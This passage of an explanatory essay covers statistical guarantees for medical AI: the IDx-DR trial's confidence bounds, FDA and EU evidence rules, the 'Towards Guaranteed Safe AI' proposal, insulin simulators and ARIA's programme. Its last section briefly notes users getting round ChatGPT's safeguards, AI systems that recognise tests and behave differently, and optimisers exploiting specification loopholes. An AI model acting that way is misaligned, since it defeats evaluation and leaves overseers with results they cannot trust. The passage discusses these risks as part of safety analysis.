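The difference matters for sensitivity because the trial did not show that it is above 85%. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients. By an exact binomial calculation, it needed to detect about 161 to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and about 179 to rule out 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues say that the higher figures, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, also reflected regulatory requirements, so the FDA may have wanted the estimates themselves to exceed them. The difference doesn't matter for specificity, since the whole confidence interval is above 82.5%.

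### What the confidence bound promises

If IDx-DR's true sensitivity were 75% or lower, a trial like this would have at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing that it was above 75%. Like the high-probability guarantees for a calibration sample, this bound allows for an unlucky draw of patients and assumes that future patients come from the same population. Here, that population is adults with diabetes who have no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and whose eyes are photographed with one model of camera.

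The calculation also treats patients as independent, although they came from only ten clinics. The trial found no significant difference in sensitivity between clinics, but with about 20 cases per clinic it could easily have missed one. More than half of the patients with retinopathy enrolled while the trial was targeting people with poorly controlled blood sugar. If these patients had more obvious disease, sensitivity could be lower in an ordinary clinic, though the trial found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity.

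Missing results add uncertainty. The reading centre could not grade 40 patients. If all 40 grades had disagreed with IDx-DR's result, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower confidence limit of 76.7%, still above 75%. IDx-DR rejected the images of another 33 patients as too poor to use, and ten of these patients had retinopathy. Counting those ten as missed would lower the observed sensitivity to 83%, but under the labelling, clinics should retest or refer such patients.

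An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to photographs taken by novices, a more demanding reference standard and less selective recruitment. A manufacturer that submitted only the laboratory result would have been very misleading about performance in primary care.

The trial measured agreement with the reading centre and did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. The FDA inferred that screening would help preserve sight from what doctors already knew about early treatment, and it considered missed cases tolerable partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and patients should be screened again. This reasoning is a reasonable clinical judgement, but the confidence interval does not cover it.

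### Zero failures still leave a failure rate of up to 3/n

IDx-DR detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. The earlier formula for the smallest calibration sample with no misses applies here too. Solved for the miss rate p instead of n, it gives the highest rate compatible with no misses at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 16 patients, the exact limit is 17%, so the perfect result is compatible with missing one such patient in six. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients with the condition and no misses.

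The rule applies only if somebody checks every case. A year without complaints about a device does not count as a test with zero failures, because a patient whose disease was missed may not find out for years.

### The next version and the next manufacturer

The special controls for this type of device require manufacturers to report sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, all with confidence intervals, but set no minimum for any of them. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* describes a later device for the same disease whose goals were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%. In a trial of 531 people, the device achieved a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%.

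Manufacturers do not always have to test a new version on new patients. For a 2022 update of IDx-DR, the manufacturer reused data from the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Reusing the data makes the versions easy to compare. But the confidence limits for these figures are valid only if the developers did not use those patients' results to improve the program, and the test can't detect any change in patients or cameras since 2017.

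### How much evidence do other devices have?

Only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports these figures from the newest count, which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues published in August.

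AuntMinnie reports that the figure in radiology was 3 of 1,059 devices. That implies about 10% in all other specialties combined, so the low overall figure mostly reflects radiology. The search used trial registries and publications, so it would miss any study that a manufacturer neither registered nor published, which a hospital couldn't examine either.

The number of test sites is often unknown too. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues examined 130 devices and found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93 of them. A result from one site provides very little evidence of how a device will perform at another hospital, because performance varies so much between hospitals.

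Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices authorised through November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, according to AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause of recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) found, in a cohort of 903 devices, more recalls among those that lacked information on supporting clinical studies. This is only an association, since those devices may differ in other ways. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because someone has to notice a fault before a manufacturer can recall the device. A model that gradually becomes miscalibrated at one hospital may never be recalled.

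### Approving changes in advance

An authorisation applies to a particular version of a device, so a manufacturer that wants to retrain its model may need a new one. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

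Such a plan could include re-certification. The manufacturer might commit to resetting the threshold at each new hospital using at least 50 local patients with the disease, and to switching the device on only if the lower confidence limit for sensitivity exceeded 75%. The plan would then contain a numerical guarantee for hospital B specifically. But a plan covers changes to the device, so if hospital B's patients change and nobody retests the model, performance can decline while the manufacturer complies fully with the plan.

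Post-market monitoring is meant to catch such declines. Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports do not measure accuracy. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking how to do this monitoring, including which performance metrics and data sources to use and what should trigger a device's reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The drift monitors described earlier can take years to detect a problem when the outcome is rare.

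### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

Generative AI models are harder to test because nobody can list all their possible inputs and outputs beforehand. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use them. The agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy.

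The paper rates risk by how independently the software acts, from providing information to taking action on its own, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the paper's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, although the software only provides information in both cases.

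The FDA would then assess a device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, an approach first reported in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Standard tests would measure ten kinds of competence, including whether the device expresses uncertainty appropriately. Clinical confirmation would follow, ranging from tests on old patient records to prospective studies. Shadow deployment, where the device runs on current patients but staff don't see its outputs, falls between the two.

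None of this is yet a numerical standard. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper skips the earlier step of explaining how a manufacturer should set the design requirements that pass marks are based on.

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a trial tests one version of a device in one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz observes that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

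The IDx-DR example shows why monitoring may not reveal missed disease. Clinics refer patients with positive results, so eye specialists would soon discover false alarms. Patients with negative results go home, and nobody would learn which of them had the disease. To measure sensitivity as precisely as the pivotal trial did, a manufacturer would in effect have to repeat it with the device already in use, arranging full examinations for about 800 patients, including those with negative results. The FDA's suggestion that independent clinicians review a sample of cases would help if the sample included enough negative results and clinicians could tell from the records which were wrong.

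### Responses and next steps

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two risk scales but wants the FDA to refine them, and warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access or discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider developers best able to evaluate their own products. That seems right for the model itself, but a developer can't evaluate hospital B's patients and records without the hospital's help.

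A related dispute concerns models that hospitals build for their own use, like hospital A's. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. A model that stays where it was built avoids the problems of transfer, though it can still drift. The case for lighter rules would be much weaker if hospital A gave its model to hospital B.

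In fiscal 2027, the FDA plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI devices, and to publish a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### The European rules

In the European Union, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer has to specify and justify how much clinical evidence the device needs, and keep collecting evidence once the device is on sale. Hospitals may build devices for their own use under lighter rules, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They may not transfer these devices to another institution.

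The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk and adds further duties for them. They must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. The instructions must state the device's accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it. Developers of systems that keep learning after sale must limit the risk of feedback, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. Like the American change control plans, the Act also lets manufacturers make changes that the original assessment covered.

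The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed that the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices.

### Numbers and duties of process

| Part of an authorisation | Numerical content | Duty of process |
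|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial | Estimates, confidence limits and a value to rule out, for the trial's population | Follow a plan fixed in advance |
| 510(k) equivalence | Often a comparison with the predicate, with no general minimum | Show the same intended use and comparable safety |
| Special controls for eye screening | Confidence intervals required, but no minimum performance | Train operators, test usability, label the device |
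| Change control plan | Pass marks for each planned change | Test and document each change |
| Post-market reporting | No limit on the error rate | Report injuries and malfunctions |
| EU accuracy and robustness duties | The manufacturer's declared accuracy, with no minimum | Manage risk and monitor the device |

The pivotal trial is the only part of an authorisation that puts a statistical bound on how often a device is wrong, and most authorised AI devices have no published prospective trial. The manufacturer's procedural duties, such as training operators or fixing faults, can still prevent harm, but they do not establish how many of a given hospital's patients the device will misdiagnose.

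## What does the clinical record show about guaranteed-safe AI for general systems?

A trial can bound the error rate of an eye-screening program because the program performs one task for one kind of patient. A general AI system may translate software or plan a laboratory experiment, and nobody can draw a representative sample of all the tasks it will face. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to give such systems quantitative guarantees anyway, using mathematical proof as well as tests.

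### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal adds three components to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

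One of the paper's examples is a medical diagnosis agent. Its world model would describe the human body and the environmental causes of disease, and its specification would require precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations. That specification is still far from something a verifier could check, because "precise" would need an error rate and whether a treatment is effective depends on what would have happened to the patient without it.

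Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models from science | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
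| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic that uses some learned human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts |

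A similar scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. Level 9 is a guaranteed upper bound on the true probability of failure, given the world model, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to check. The paper sets level 8 as the minimum.

### How small errors in the model add up

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and a footnote in the paper gives a simple way to allow for errors in it. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, the probability that it does so in reality is at least

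(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, then (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 37%. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes takes 1,000 steps in three and a half days.

The 37% is a minimum, since many errors in a model do no harm. But the formula requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If 0.001 is only the overall chance of an error at each step, every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the minimum would be zero.

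To support 99% confidence over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing this by testing takes about 300,000 steps with no model errors, under the conditions in which the system will run.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. A day of insulin dosing has 288 steps, over which the minimum probability of safety is 75%. Daily approval would make each proof easier, but the risk would still accumulate over a week unless each renewal also corrected errors in the model.

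### The clinical guarantees have the same parts

| Part | Conformal prediction | Bounds on a treatment's effect |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Exchangeability | A valid instrument, or a limit Λ on confounding |
| Specification | The prediction set contains the outcome at least 90% of the time | The range contains the average effect |
| Verifier | The ranking argument | The proof that the bounds are valid |

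On the paper's scales, conformal prediction has an excellent verifier. The ranking argument bounds the probability of a miss in less than a page, so it would reach level 10. The specification, coverage, is a hand-written rule for one limited property, which is level 3. The world model is closest to level 0. The method openly states its assumption of exchangeability, but that assumption does not describe how diseases, doctors and record systems produce the data.

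The largest clinical failures came from the parts with low levels, the world model and the specification, and not from incorrect theorems. The kidney disease models that moved from India to Boston failed because their world model assumed exchangeability, which was false. The XGBoost model met its overall target while missing most deaths because of the choice of specification.

A few problems came from how the theorem was applied. For example, the sepsis study tuned its method on its calibration patients, and the EEG experiment probably contained a mistake. A verifier that checked the code and data handling could catch such mistakes, so stronger verification would have prevented some of the problems in the clinical record, but not the worst ones.

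### Does the proposal only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that once a verifier has proved a system safe according to a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend that effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why, but still considers formal verification a useful part of a wider portfolio. The clinical failures fit the objection about matching models to reality well.

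The clinical record supports another of the talk's objections less well. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even small modern AI models have billions of parameters, far too many for current verification tools to analyze. But conformal prediction gives valid coverage for a neural network without examining its parameters, and the 2024 proposal can also check outputs instead of the network. The difficulty of understanding a model's internals therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee about its outputs.

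Dalrymple and colleagues address the problem of inaccurate world models by allowing a model to be vague as long as it is sound, meaning that it never rules out something that can happen. They suggest that a world model could include a range of possible human behaviours rather than an exact prediction, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in that range. Similarly, a prediction that a patient will stay in hospital for 2 to 20 days may be right when a prediction of 6 days is wrong.

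The clinical methods provide some evidence on whether such cautious models remain useful. At the highest level of world model, the specification must hold in every possible world. The close medical equivalents of this level give guarantees that are sound but almost useless for treating patients. Bounds on a treatment's average effect that make no assumptions can never show whether the treatment helps or harms, and intervals that guarantee coverage for every kind of patient generally have infinite expected length.

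Sound bounds can be useful when some information about the world is available. Worst-case prediction sets that allow any kind of patient to be five times as common at the new hospital are only 41% wider if errors are normally distributed. In the senior doctor's rota example, an instrument narrowed the effect bounds from 100 points to 40. But these results rely on assumptions that a hospital can't confirm from its own records, and a factor of five would have been too small for the kidney disease models.

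Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible, because a dangerous system would need to carry out complicated plans reliably. This doesn't quite follow, because a system can carry out a plan by predicting a single route to its goal, while a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm. A doctor may know that an antibiotic will probably cure an infection without being able to bound everything else that could happen to the patient.

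Their last reply is more convincing. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Because conformal prediction's assumption is explicit, hospital B can tell before installing a model that hospital A's guarantee may not apply. But people sometimes overlook a stated assumption, as the sepsis study's claim about use across hospitals showed.

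### Tests depend on assumptions too

The clinical record doesn't support relying on testing alone either. Epic's first sepsis model performed much worse in Michigan than in Epic's own analysis. Dalrymple and colleagues point out more generally that a test is informative only if its inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, and that the inputs in use are likely to change over time.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with a failure rate of exactly one per million miles would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, and the 95% upper confidence limit is about three per million. The test result would also no longer apply if people started to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars,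 as they may once they get used to them. Similarly, when clinicians respond to a model's alerts, they change the outcomes it predicts, so its earlier test results may no longer apply.

Engineers often lower failure rates by combining components. If two independent components each fail 10% of the time, both fail together only 1% of the time. This calculation can go badly wrong when errors are not independent, as in the kidney disease study. In Boston, its five models shared the same missing inputs and the same change in population. Each model missed the true outcome for at least 75% of patients, so any two must both have missed it for at least half of the patients.

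*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes to keep checking the world model while the system runs. Delgrange points out that current methods for verifying a system as it learns need an accurate model of the relevant dangers, need to know the environment's full dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A verifier that tracked where the model had been tested would mark the route as uncertified.

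Guaranteed-safe AI is a research agenda without experiments, but it resembles re-certification and adaptive conformal inference. Both can repair a guarantee without a correct model of what changed, if outcomes arrive soon enough. Gathering enough outcomes can take years when the outcome is death in a small intensive care unit, but blood glucose is much easier to monitor.

### The insulin simulator that regulators accepted

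People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump automatically. Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, identify too much and too little insulin as the main hazards. A specification is therefore fairly easy to write. For example, it could require glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dl.

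A regulator has also accepted a world model. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) report in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the FDA agreed in 2008 to let developers use the simulator in place of preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, researchers have not used animal experiments to design control algorithms for these treatments since then.

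The simulator's equations track glucose and insulin as they move between the stomach, gut, blood, liver and other tissues. Each virtual patient is a list of values for the equations' parameters, such as how strongly insulin lowers glucose. The 2008 version had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. It can simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so developers can test extreme situations that would be dangerous for real patients.

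Experts built and checked these equations, so the simulator would probably count as a level 3 world model. It still left out things that matter to patients:

| What the simulator left out or simplified | Consequence or later change |
|---|---|
| How insulin acts when glucose is very low | The 2008 version underestimated low blood glucose, and the 2013 version added new equations |
| Variation among people with diabetes | The 2008 version took it from adults without diabetes and changed only the averages |
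| Changes in insulin sensitivity during the day | The same meal had the same effect at any hour until the 2017 version |
| Physical activity | The simulator could not show how exercise lowers glucose |

The first omission is the most serious because low glucose is the immediate danger of too much insulin. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* gives the underestimation of low glucose as the reason for the 2013 revision. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports the change over the day, and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* reports the missing physical activity.

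The FDA accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions only for simulating a single meal. Dalla Man and colleagues warn that simulating several meals would not be realistic, because the parameters did not vary over time. By their count, 32 academic research groups had used the 2008 version, in 63 journal papers.

The 2013 version also discarded roughly the 5% of virtual patients with the most unusual combinations of parameters. This removed physiologically implausible patients, which makes sense for a realistic simulation. But a sound world model would keep every patient who could exist, since a standard controller is most likely to fail on unusual patients.

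Even within the simulator, a controller's results depend on the conditions its developers choose. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) retested a controller that had performed well, this time with 100 virtual patients, large meals, and errors in the sensor and pump. The patients were at high risk of low glucose under these conditions. A revised controller, which accounted for insulin still active in the body and automatically adjusted how cautiously it dosed, kept the risk low and glucose in range 86% of the time.

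Developers now use the same approach for AI controllers. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a deep reinforcement learning controller on 10 adult and 10 child virtual patients. Even if these 20 were a random sample of real patients and none came to harm, the rate of harm could be as high as 14%.

### What a proof about insulin dosing would add

Simulation is a form of testing, so it is a weak verifier on the paper's scale. A formal proof could cover every combination of parameters within a stated range instead of 300 virtual patients, but a proof based on the 2008 equations would have contained the same errors about low glucose. Dalrymple and colleagues list medical device software among the areas where engineers already write safety specifications.

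In the 2013 version of the simulator, virtual adults need between 0.27 and 1.19 units of insulin per kilogram of body weight a day. The simulator estimates how far one unit lowers glucose, in mg/dl, by dividing 1,700 by the total daily dose. A cautious proof would therefore have to allow for one unit lowering a 70 kg adult's glucose by anywhere from about 20 to 90 mg/dl.

Suppose an adult's glucose is 250 mg/dl, and an insulin controller must guarantee that one dose won't lower it below 70. If the only information available is that each unit lowers glucose by 20 to 90 mg/dl, the guarantee has to allow for a fall of 90 per unit, so the largest permitted dose is 2 units. In the least sensitive patient, that dose would lower glucose only to 210. The bound prevents an overdose but leaves this patient with too little insulin, which is the other main hazard.

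Better information about the individual patient makes a sound bound useful. If one unit is known to lower this patient's glucose by 16 to 24 mg/dl, the controller can give 7.5 units, which would bring glucose to about 100 if the true figure is 20. But the proof then depends on that estimate, which illness or exercise can change.

Suppose the most sensitive patient receives the cautious dose of 2 units and then goes for a run that lowers glucose by another 30 mg/dl. Glucose falls to 40 mg/dl, which is dangerously low. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumed that only insulin changes glucose.

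A glucose sensor can reveal such an error within minutes. It can also establish long-run guarantees much faster. With adaptive conformal inference, hospital A needed 10,000 patients, or ten years, to guarantee an average miss rate within one percentage point of its target. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces 10,000 readings in 35 days. If each interval forecasts glucose half an hour ahead, each outcome arrives six readings late, and the same guarantee takes about seven months. The guarantee still applies only to the average over time, so several misses could occur in one night.

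The simulator's success also depended on its limited role. It replaced preclinical tests, and developers still tested their systems in people afterwards. *Diabetes Technology* emphasises that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients, though simulation can rule out poor designs before anybody uses them.

### Guarantees for medical language models

A language model that answers medical questions falls between a prediction model and a general AI system. It covers a narrower subject than a general assistant, but it can produce any text, so a statistician cannot list all possible outcomes and rule some out.

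One solution is to have the model write several answers and keep enough of them that at least one is acceptable with a stated probability. The study of AI-written X-ray reports described earlier did this with ten drafts. The main difficulty was the specification, because an automatic program poorly predicted which drafts radiologists would accept. Human judgement is only a level 1 specification on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, but here it was more meaningful than an automatic rule.

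The method is also limited by the drafts it chooses from. If 40% of patients have no acceptable draft among their ten, it can select an acceptable one for at most 60% of patients, so it can't reach a 70% target.

The method can instead remove doubtful statements from a single answer. It gives each statement a confidence score, deletes those below a cutoff, and counts a loss of 1 if any remaining statement is false. Raising the cutoff deletes more statements and never adds a false one, so conformal risk control applies. With a 10% limit, at most 10% of answers would contain a false statement on average, if new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions.

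An answer can be harmful even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the model writes that ibuprofen relieves knee pain and that people with kidney disease should avoid it. If the method gives the warning a lower confidence score and deletes it, the remaining answer is true but could harm a patient with kidney disease. A blank answer would always meet the limit because it contains no false statements.

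Exchangeability is also harder to defend for a conversation than for a list of separate questions. Each answer affects what the patient asks next, so later questions may differ from anything in the calibration sample. Errors also accumulate. If each answer has a 90% chance of containing no false statement, and errors are independent, the chance that 20 answers contain none is only 12%.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that harmless advice is difficult to specify. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. They consider requiring only that a system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to find out what the system believes.

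### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas, a programme led by Dalrymple, has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million over four years to it in 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme's aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The programme was meant to provide the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

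A year later, ARIA ended its search for a team to develop specialised AI for this work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI to tools for writing and checking mathematical models, specifications and proofs.

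Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will therefore focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Possible later applications include medical device controllers and hospital triage, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

The two reasons for the change concern politics and the pace of AI progress, and neither is evidence that the original approach cannot work. But the new order of work starts where a world model is easiest to write. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have been slow and expensive for large systems, and AI could make them much cheaper.

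Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The clinical record supports this priority. Proofs for conformal prediction are already easy and reliable, and its failures came mostly from assumptions and specifications. However, hospitals also lack outcomes for their own patients, which better software cannot supply before they occur.

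### Where hospitals are a poor guide

In some ways, guaranteeing safety is harder for general AI systems than the clinical record suggests, because attackers search these systems for weaknesses, which diseases do not do to prediction models. If a system responds dangerously to one request in 1,000, ordinary users may rarely notice, but an attacker who finds that request can send it every time. Guarantees about averages, such as coverage, provide almost no protection against this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

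An AI system that can recognise a test might also behave differently during it, so the calibration results might be unrepresentative even if the test used exactly the right tasks. Patients in a calibration sample do not raise this concern, because their diseases do not depend on which sample a statistician puts them in.

Most clinical prediction models only make estimates, and people decide what to do with them. A system that acts can bring about situations that its developers never tested, and each action affects what happens next. But Hatfield-Dodds points out that a simple loop turns a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out.

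Flaws in the specification also matter more for systems that act, because these systems may find ways to satisfy it that nobody intended. The brain-scan experiment described earlier showed a mild version of this. The optimiser met the limit on the average share of tumour missed by allowing more errors at small, difficult hospitals. A more capable optimiser would probably find more such loopholes.

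Some kinds of software can have stronger guarantees than the clinical record suggests. For example, when a program translates code from one language to another, the translated code must do the same as the original for every permitted input, which is a precise specification. The inputs are data in a known format, and the rules of both languages are fully available, so a proof can cover every case without a model of people or disease.

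The choice of property can matter as much as the choice of system. Hatfield-Dodds criticises an earlier proposal for DNA synthesis machines that would prove their products safe for humans, estimating that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a much narrower requirement, that a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise them, but would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

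Engineers face the same choice with medical devices. To prove that an insulin pump never delivers more than its programmed maximum, they need an accurate description of its software and hardware, but not a model of the patient. Proving that the maximum is safe would also require knowing how that patient responds to insulin, including after a missed meal or a long run.
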